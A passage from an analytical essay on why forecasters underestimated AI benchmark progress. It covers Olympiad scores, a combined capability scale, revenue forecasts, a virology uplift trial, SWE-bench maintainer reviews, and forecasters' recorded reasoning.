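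Outsiders also tested models on the 2026 problems. Deedy Das, an investor, reported 42 points for each of four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, gives the best score for each of several models in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. The table compares some of these scores with the UK team's average.

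| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK team average | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 |

These scores are approximate. Kimi K3 got 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, so a different marker or number of attempts may change a score by 7 points. DeepSeek's 30 points, which took 12 cents of computing, are only one above the gold line of 29, so they don't establish a gold-level result. The top models have much more room for marking errors. GPT-5.6 Sol could lose 13 points and still reach the gold line.

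An easy set of problems can't explain these results. It may still have made the first AI gold come earlier, because the 2025 systems might have fallen short on an ordinary set, and the 2026 results come from newer models. Even then, AI would probably have reached gold in 2026, so the easy set would have moved the date by about a year. That could decide whether a forecast with a fixed deadline came true, but it is a small part of the error for anyone who expected AI to need another decade.

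By January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) had given about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of that year's IMO, and in August it counted the prediction as "decisively achieved".

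## Whether the gains appear on other tests and in practical work

The Olympiad results are hard to explain by leaks or lucky guesses, but they cover only one kind of problem. If AI systems became more capable than forecasters expected, their scores should have risen on many other tests too, and people should be getting more done with them. Scores on other tests largely fit this pattern. The evidence from practical work is more mixed, partly because doing a job takes more than the skill a benchmark measures.

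### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks are hard to compare because few models take all of them and each is informative for only a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 of them on a single scale. They assumed that each model m has one ability, C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

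A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. It is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them together, looking for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Models scored on several tests show how the tests compare in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scores 78% on a practice version of the AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath, which is evidence that FrontierMath is harder. The researchers can then compare a model scored on only the first of these tests with one scored on only the second. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these models do little to link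 the tests.

The scores determine only differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier test. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 41 benchmarks and uses the same kind of scale, but with larger numbers.

Under the formula, equal mistakes about ability can also produce very different forecast misses. Suppose forecasters expect the best model to score 50% on two tests, one with a slope of 1 and one with a slope of 3, and its ability turns out to be 0.3 units higher than they thought. It scores 57% on the first test and 71% on the second, so the forecasts miss by 7 and 21 percentage points.

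### The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues estimate an ability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5, one of the two strongest models when they wrote in late 2025. On a test where GPT-4 scores 50%, a 1.05-unit rise would lift the score to 74% if the test's slope is 1 and to 96% if it is 3. No single leaked or badly marked test could produce such a rise, because the estimate depends on many tests.

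The researchers also compared their scale with METR's time horizons and fitted this relationship:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The combined scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. The median is 62% among the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. This agreement is encouraging, but newer models score higher on almost everything, so any two measures of AI progress will tend to correlate. METR's tasks are also tests, so agreement with them cannot show that a model is useful in an ordinary workplace.

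Forecasters who had used this scale instead of a single benchmark would still sometimes have underestimated progress. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' ability up to September 2024, and the following year's models scored slightly above it. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The training changes the model, so it counts as capability, but these models also use more computing time on each question, which counts as elicitation, and the scale does not separate the two.

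Progress may have sped up before that. In the best fit to the data, ability rises by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is only suggestive, because the same method showed a doubling of speed in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. The possible speed-up came too late to explain why Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2022 and 2023 results by wide margins, but it could have contributed to underestimates for the end of 2024 and for 2025.

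### Artifacts that combining tests does not remove

A combined scale handles saturation well because harder tests can still distinguish models after easier ones saturate. It also dilutes problems that affect only one benchmark. Suppose a model has taken ten tests with slopes of 1 and difficulties close to its ability. If a leak adds 10 points to its score on one of them, its estimated ability rises by only about 0.04 units, which is less than a month of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year.

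If leaks add 10 points to a model's score on all ten tests, its estimated ability rises by 0.4 units, or almost nine months of progress. Leaked questions spread over time, so newer models have had more opportunity to train on them, which would make progress look too fast. If leaks helped every model equally, they would only make the tests look easier and leave the models' estimated abilities unchanged.

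Faulty questions have the opposite effect, making the strongest models look weaker than they are. The formula assumes that a perfect model can score 100%. If wrong answer keys limit scores on a test to 58%, as they may have done on the old version of FrontierMath, a model that solves every sound problem will seem only slightly better than one that solves half the test. Easier tests with fewer errors would partly correct the estimate.

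The scale also includes the effects of better prompts, scaffolds and longer computing time. Epoch AI uses consistent setups for the tests it runs itself, but many scores come from other organisations with their own methods. If developers steadily get better at testing their models, that will account for part of the rise in estimated ability.

Combining tests can also hide differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench. A forecaster could therefore be right about overall ability and still miss the score on a test in which one company had specialised. The 38 benchmarks also lack realism and lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and adding more tests of the same kind would not correct that.

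### Computing power, papers and share prices

Forecasts about other aspects of AI can show whether people underestimated progress in general or only test scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly.

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the Metaculus crowd's closing forecast at which the result fell. He reversed the scale for benchmarks where a lower score is better. If a crowd has no bias, the results should be spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. Too many high percentiles mean that the crowd underestimated progress.

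The crowd's forecasts showed no overall bias across the 69 questions because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. In a regression, the errors in each of these three other categories differed significantly from those on benchmarks.

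Prieto considers the explanation that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. He has doubts because some of the measures other than tests have little to do with AI's usefulness. Several questions about computing power relied on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines lacked the graphics chips that AI developers use. Another measure, the number of papers posted over six months, depends heavily on conference dates.

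Computing power and papers are resources for AI research, not benefits from it. If there was less of both than forecasters expected and scores still rose faster, researchers must have got more out of what they had, which would make the benchmark gains more impressive. Only the economic questions concern AI's practical effects, but share prices also depend on interest rates and investors' hopes.

The study helps assess one artifact, the last-minute record that inflated the 2022 MATH miss. Prieto examined the tournament's biggest surprises and did not think any came from a paper published just before the deadline. But the forecasts are weak evidence about whether AI's practical effects lagged in later years, because most came due before ChatGPT or soon after its release, when few people were paying for language models.

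### Revenue in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast a more direct sign of use, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it is higher than the year's actual revenue when a company is growing. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result, but only 57.7% of these ranges did, the lowest share for any question with such ranges.

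Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualized revenue. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations respondents gave and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 could have meant either. The survey also supplied annualized figures as a starting point, so anyone who multiplied them would have made an annualized forecast even without knowing the term.

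The survey's starting figure was a bigger problem. It was $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure would account for 40% of the $14.4 billion miss.

That is the most it could plausibly explain. Someone who knew that the figure was from August would have had 16 months of growth to forecast, and a 3.4-fold rise over 16 months is a 2.5-fold rise per year. Applying that rate to the correct December figure gives $16 billion again. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8-fold, so even a forecaster who started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

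Customers were therefore buying AI services much faster than people who already expected rapid progress had predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improved only on tests. But revenue can also grow because more people discover an unchanged product, and it doesn't measure how much work each customer gets done. On the survey's other question about AI's wider effects, respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

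### Inflated scores and partial tests

A model can score high on a test and still be of little practical benefit for two reasons. The score may be inflated, so that the model would do worse on new questions of the same kind. Or the score may be accurate, but the test covers only part of the job.

Suppose a job has two steps, and a benchmark tests only the first. The benchmark score rises from 50% to 90%, while the second step still succeeds 30% of the time. If the score is accurate, the success rate for the whole job rises from 15% to 27%. If leaks inflated the score and the model's true accuracy on the first step is only 60%, the job's success rate rises to 18%. In both cases, the success rate rises by far fewer points than the benchmark score.

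Fresh questions can show whether the model's 90% score is accurate. The model would score 90% on them again if it is, but only 60% if the original score was inflated. Improving the untested step would also help more if the score is accurate. If that step succeeded 60% of the time instead of 30%, the model would complete 54% of jobs with an accurate score, compared with 36% with an inflated one.

An inflated score can excuse a forecaster for missing a benchmark result. The fact that a test covers only part of a job does not excuse the miss, but it does limit what the miss implies about when AI will be able to do the whole job.

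### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 was compared with each expert on questions from that expert's field, it outscored 94% of the experts.

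The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, one of the organisations that created the test, found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

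Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested whether such models helped beginners. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the safety filters turned off. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

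Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. A 27% success rate in the group with language models would have meant about 21 people completing the tasks, but only four did. It is less certain that the forecasters overestimated how much the models would help. Their medians imply that people with models would succeed 2.25 times as often as those without. With only nine successes in the whole trial, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results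 do not rule out the predicted effect.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial to get a more precise estimate. On a typical task, they estimate that people with language models would succeed 1.4 times as often as people without them, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' two median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, closer to this estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists' forecasts were still furthest from the results, mainly because they expected beginners to do well even without AI.

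The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The researchers also split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a higher share of the model users reached 21 of them. But this help did not lead to more people finishing all three main tasks in eight weeks.

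Hong and colleagues suggest that the test and the trial measured different things. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. The models also had weaknesses, such as often giving incorrect DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

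None of this shows that o3's score on the virology test was inflated. A model can diagnose a failed experiment better than most experts and still be of limited help to a beginner who has to run one. So despite the trial's results, the people who expected AI to pass the test after 2030 greatly underestimated what models knew.

The trial's result may not hold for newer models or more experienced users. In contrast to the trial, the AI Digest survey suggests that forecasts were too low. Its median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people create chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and the company did so. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But the rating is a judgment about what a model might enable, while the trial measured what people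 managed to do.

### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

Software allows a closer comparison because people can examine the same solutions that earned the benchmark score. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

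METR divided the models' approval rates by the 68% baseline for human fixes, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it. About half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough to accept without changes.

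The reasons for rejection show both problems described above. Some solutions did not fix the bug or broke other parts of the program. The automatic tests should have rejected these solutions, and accepting them inflated the score. Other solutions worked but were wordy or ignored the project's coding standards. A test can accurately measure whether code works and still miss these faults, because it does not measure whether others can maintain the code.

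The maintainers could also approve solutions that the automatic tests reject, which would make the benchmark score too low. METR had them review rejected solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one problem. Correcting for this hardly changed the result. OpenAI's audit found far more problems whose tests were unfair, but it examined only problems that OpenAI's own model had repeatedly failed to solve, which were much more likely to have faulty tests.

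For forecasts of progress, it matters whether the gap between benchmark scores and approval rates is growing. If the gap is constant, the benchmark exaggerates how useful models are but not how fast they improve. METR found that scores rose about 10 points a year faster than approval rates, but 4 points faster, with a standard error of 12, when it counted only models that had held the record. This is weak evidence that the benchmark exaggerated the speed of progress.

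The newer models' rejected solutions were often less seriously flawed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly rose, but many more solutions passed the automatic tests and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved mostly in code quality. A forecaster who looked only at approval rates would have missed Opus 4's progress.

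The 24-point gap is an estimate of how far the score overstates what people get from a model without further effort. Some of it would disappear with better elicitation. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. METR does not claim that models are unable to write acceptable code.

### From writing code to releasing software

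Even acceptable code is only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first suggested the next lines of code, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third could work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three:

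| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because some developers from the same time might have been using AI privately. People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect, so the researchers chose comparison developers who were equally active on the matching day. They also checked that the method did not show similar effects for ordinary programming tools.

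The first generation of tools raised the number of commits by 40%, the first two generations together by 140%, and all three by 180%. The increases also followed the releases of important new models. Leaked test questions can't explain this pattern, because the developers were working on their own projects. This is some of the best evidence that recent models are more useful for everyday programming, although more commits don't necessarily mean better software.

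Demirer and colleagues think the effect shrinks at later stages because people still have to review changes, combine them and prepare releases. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows what this means:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that AI helps to write, and H is the human work that follows. Both start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights on A and H are an illustrative assumption, but the limit exists for any weights. Once code is plentiful, almost all further gains must come from human work.

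Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use.

Earlier evidence on programming was more negative. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%. The best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified at the time, and METR thinks the low approval rates may help to explain why the tools were not more useful. The GitHub study's newer tools and broader group of developers probably explain part of the difference in results, but that study also counted activity and releases, whereas the trial measured productivity.

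### Fast scores and slow usefulness

The gap between tests and practical work helps explain why people who agree about future benchmark scores can disagree about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, and his median date for human-level AI was around 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects it to take several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards AI that can do all human work.

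Benchmarks favour tasks that are short, well defined and easy to mark, and much of real work is none of these, which supports Erdil's side of the argument. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning tasks give quick feedback and rarely have to be done in parallel, whereas actual AI research can involve several projects at once and millions of lines of code. A model could therefore match experts on all seven RE-Bench tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

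The argument for Lifland's view is that the missing skills may improve along with the tested ones. The changes between Claude models in METR's study and the growing effect of each generation of programming tools both fit this. AI could also start to take over the later stages of a job, removing the human bottlenecks that now limit its effect. The second and third generations of tools already do more than write code.

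Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. The biology trial and the small rise in software releases also fit his view. Revenue fits it badly because it grew faster than even people with short timelines had expected.

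Some forecasters already make this distinction in their own predictions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting future events. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who predicted an early win also thought it would mean little. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, which suit AI better than politics does, so the test covers only part of a forecaster's work. Developers can also enter many systems, so one may eventually win by luck.

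Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to play down such a win, but the objections come from the survey's respondents. If AI passes the test early, these forecasters will have been right about the score without having predicted that AI would replace them.

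## What forecasters' own reasoning shows

Some forecasters recorded the reasons for their forecasts, which can help explain why they missed. A forecaster who misjudged AI's ability would probably have expressed doubt that AI could solve the problems. One who overlooked benchmark artifacts probably wrote nothing about tools, repeated attempts or leaked questions. One who used a poor forecasting method would have given too narrow a range or started from an outdated figure.

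These signs are imperfect because most forecasters explained little or nothing, and someone who didn't mention calculators may still have thought of them. A remark can also fit two explanations. Someone who says "These problems are too hard for AI" is judging ability, but may not have looked up the current record.

### Doubts about MATH before Minerva

In August 2021, when the MATH record was 6.9%, Hypermind's forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this progress would be remarkably fast. He wrote that a system solving more than half of the problems would impress him, and that reaching 80% by about 2028, as the forecast trend implied, seemed wild. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI.

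These are doubts about ability, but they rested on very few tests. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review recalled that in 2021 the only MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. The reader thought forecasters should have used wider ranges and put the chance of an 80% score above 5%, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters with the same doubts about AI might have made a smaller error if they had checked how fast scores usually rise on new benchmarks.

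The superforecasters probably did not know about Google's Minerva model when they made their first XPT forecasts. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and participants typically submitted these forecasts in July 2022, just after Google had announced Minerva's score of 50.3%. Anyone who knew about Minerva and still chose 55% would have been almost certain that two and a half years of further work would add less than 5 points. Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had missed Minerva, perhaps because some ran out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher, possibly just because they had heard about Minerva.

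Not knowing about Minerva explains the low starting point, but it doesn't fully justify the range. A superforecaster who thought the record was still 7% was about 95% sure that it would stay below 55%. That confidence suggests real doubt about what AI would be able to do.

By the final stage, at least one participant had compared the 12.7% forecast from Steinhardt's contest with the 50.3% result and taken the gap as a warning not to underestimate progress again. A correction like this can improve a forecast even if the forecaster doesn't know whether better models, voting or leaked questions caused the earlier miss.

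### Effects of the platform

The participant who blamed Hypermind's limit on ranges and its display of current scores was relying on memory. Eli Lifland, who also forecast on Hypermind, had notes from the time, in which he asked why the maximum standard deviation for MMLU was so low. After the result was known, he estimated a 40% chance that it would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been freer to choose the range. On MATH, he hadn't used the widest range available. He would have liked to combine several distributions, as Metaculus allows, but thought the result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain some of the overconfidence on MMLU, but very little of the miss on MATH.

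The effect of showing forecasters current scores is harder to judge. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was only 5 points above the record at the time. Forecasters may have stayed too close to the score they were shown, or they may have expected progress to slow.

The participant who criticised the interface also asked whether forecasts that nobody had updated were distorting the 2023 medians. The effect on MATH can't have been large, because the median forecast for June 2023 rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% in July 2022.

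Forecasters may also have put in little effort because Hypermind's prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark came to about $20 per person for each yearly question. But Steinhardt paid the Samotsvety group around $2,500 for a single forecast, and its members underestimated MATH too.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 are a useful contrast because he published his reasoning in full. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he and his research group spent an hour on them. For MATH, they combined several approaches:

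- **Possible improvements.** They estimated the gain from each likely method. Choosing better among a model's attempts could easily add 8 points, more mathematical training about 5, and a better-trained base model about 4. Assuming that somebody made a serious attempt, Steinhardt's median for the total gain was 21 points, which gave a score of 71%.
- **The past trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have led to 85% a year later. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after the first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier speed and again got 71%.
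- **The chance of no progress.** From how often companies had published major language models and mathematics papers, he estimated a 12% chance that the record would hardly move.

He settled on a median of 73% after seeing the Metaculus crowd at 74%. The result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile. For MMLU, where he relied more on the trend, the result fell at his 66th percentile.

Part of this success came from wide ranges. His 10th to 90th percentile range for MATH was 55% to 90%, which covered most plausible outcomes. Two results are also too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

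He paid close attention to elicitation, including voting, calculators and better prompts. None of his seven main considerations for MATH was about leaked questions or wrong answer keys. His forecast still wasn't far off, but that doesn't prove leaks were unimportant, because errors in his other estimates could have offset their effect.

The largest potential gain on Steinhardt's list was a better way of choosing among attempts. OpenAI achieved this with its judge model, but the rules excluded the result. Steinhardt later attributed most of the official gain to a larger, better-trained model and to training it on its own solutions. His predicted total was nearly right, but the gain came from a different mix of sources than he had expected.

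Steinhardt's forecast for 2024 shows the value of a wide range more clearly. His median for MATH was 80.7% and the XPT's AI experts had a median of 80%, so they expected similar progress. But his 95th percentile was 97.5%, while theirs was 95%, barely above the 94.8% that models had reached by January 2025. He thinks he did better here mainly because he had practised calibration.

### The 2025 survey

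The AI Digest survey collected written reasons from people who had already seen several years of rapid progress. Binksmith and colleagues kept it open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and recruited respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part. Professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73% of them, but most of those with experience had five years or less.

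Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Benchmark | Record at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
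|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On average, 81% of the survey respondents' ranges contained the result, almost exactly the 80% they had aimed for. In Hypermind's contest, two of the four results for 2022 fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, so the survey's respondents seem to have judged their own uncertainty much better.

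This evidence covers only five outcomes, so it is weaker than the number of respondents suggests. Only about four in ten of those who answered a question also gave a usable range. The OSWorld share may also be too high, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publishing its analysis.

### Why respondents missed some scores

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents said the tasks were hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Their doubt was understandable, since the fastest professional teams had needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per task. This doubt is the clearest sign in the survey that people underestimated AI's ability. But the survey also gave respondents an outdated record, which could account for half of the miss, and other respondents expected companies to keep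 high scores private.

The SWE-bench forecasts show that people can overcorrect for artifacts. Some respondents pointed out that companies tune their models to this benchmark, and that some people's job is to raise the score. Others argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, or that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. These arguments led respondents to forecast scores near 90%, but the record stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI considers the arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled by the lower result.

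On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents thought that models would struggle because the tasks required them to understand images. But a model can complete many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. These respondents may have been right about models' weakness with images but wrong about what the test required. Points gained by avoiding the screen are an artifact if OSWorld is supposed to measure whether AI can use a screen as people do, but not if it is supposed to measure whether AI can complete the tasks by any means.

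The median forecast for RE-Bench was close to the actual result, but some individual forecasts were poor. People who predicted less than 0.9 gave few real reasons, and some described their answers as naive guesses. Others predicted average scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum. They might have disagreed with that estimate, but Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered it.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

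OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. These differences must be in percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% already exceeded the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

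The combined median of 40% came within a point of the result because it mixed forecasts made before the announcement, which were much too low, with later ones that were too high. A different mix of early and late responses could have produced a large underestimate or an overestimate, so the close match is weak evidence that respondents understood how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

Epoch AI's reviewer was also too optimistic. In May 2025, the reviewer expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thought in hindsight that even 75% had not been an unreasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that solved most of both would score close to 75%. The reviewer blamed the error on reacting too strongly to o3 and on trusting the difficulty levels, which don't separate the problems AI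 can solve from those it can't.

That explanation came before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's many faulty problems. If the best model had solved about 70% of the sound problems, the reviewer's reasoning about AI's ability was nearly right and looked wrong because of the faulty ones.

### AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench

In *AI 2027*, Lifland and his co-authors made an even more aggressive forecast, predicting that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The record rose to only 74.5%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

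The scenario's starting point of 72% may have been part of the problem. It was almost the same as the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which the AI Digest survey excluded because it was a best-of-five result. If the 72% came from o3, the scenario started from a score that models had not yet reached with single attempts, and the true improvement was larger than 2.5 points.

This overestimate is also not independent of the one in the survey, because Lifland helped run the survey and both forecasts came from a community that expected rapid progress.

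The AI Futures Project estimates that, across all its numerical predictions, AI advanced at about 65% of the speed in its scenario. It averages the predictions by category so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15, does not dominate the result. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

One prediction looked too fast because of a graphing error. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time. This time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical scenario from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph. Anyone scoring the graph would conclude that the forecasters had overestimated AI progress, although their model was almost exactly right.

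### Experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro

A panel of experts again made forecasts that were too low in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey conducted from November 20 to December 20, 2025. Participants predicted the best future score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Institute published the results.

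Leaked questions are a less likely explanation here than on older tests, because *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) continually adds new problems to reduce contamination. However, GPT-5.2 was scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025 and was released later, so some of them could have been in its training data.

The small number of problems is a bigger concern. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved at least one, and together they had solved three. In the reader's view, GPT-5.2 had added only two problems to those AI could already solve, a smaller advance than individual models' scores suggest.

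Luck also matters with so few problems. A score of 5 out of 15 (33%) is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The resolution rule makes lucky scores count for more, because the 33% remains the minimum result even if models do worse on later sets. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five in a set of 15, and a 51% chance of doing so at least once over four sets.

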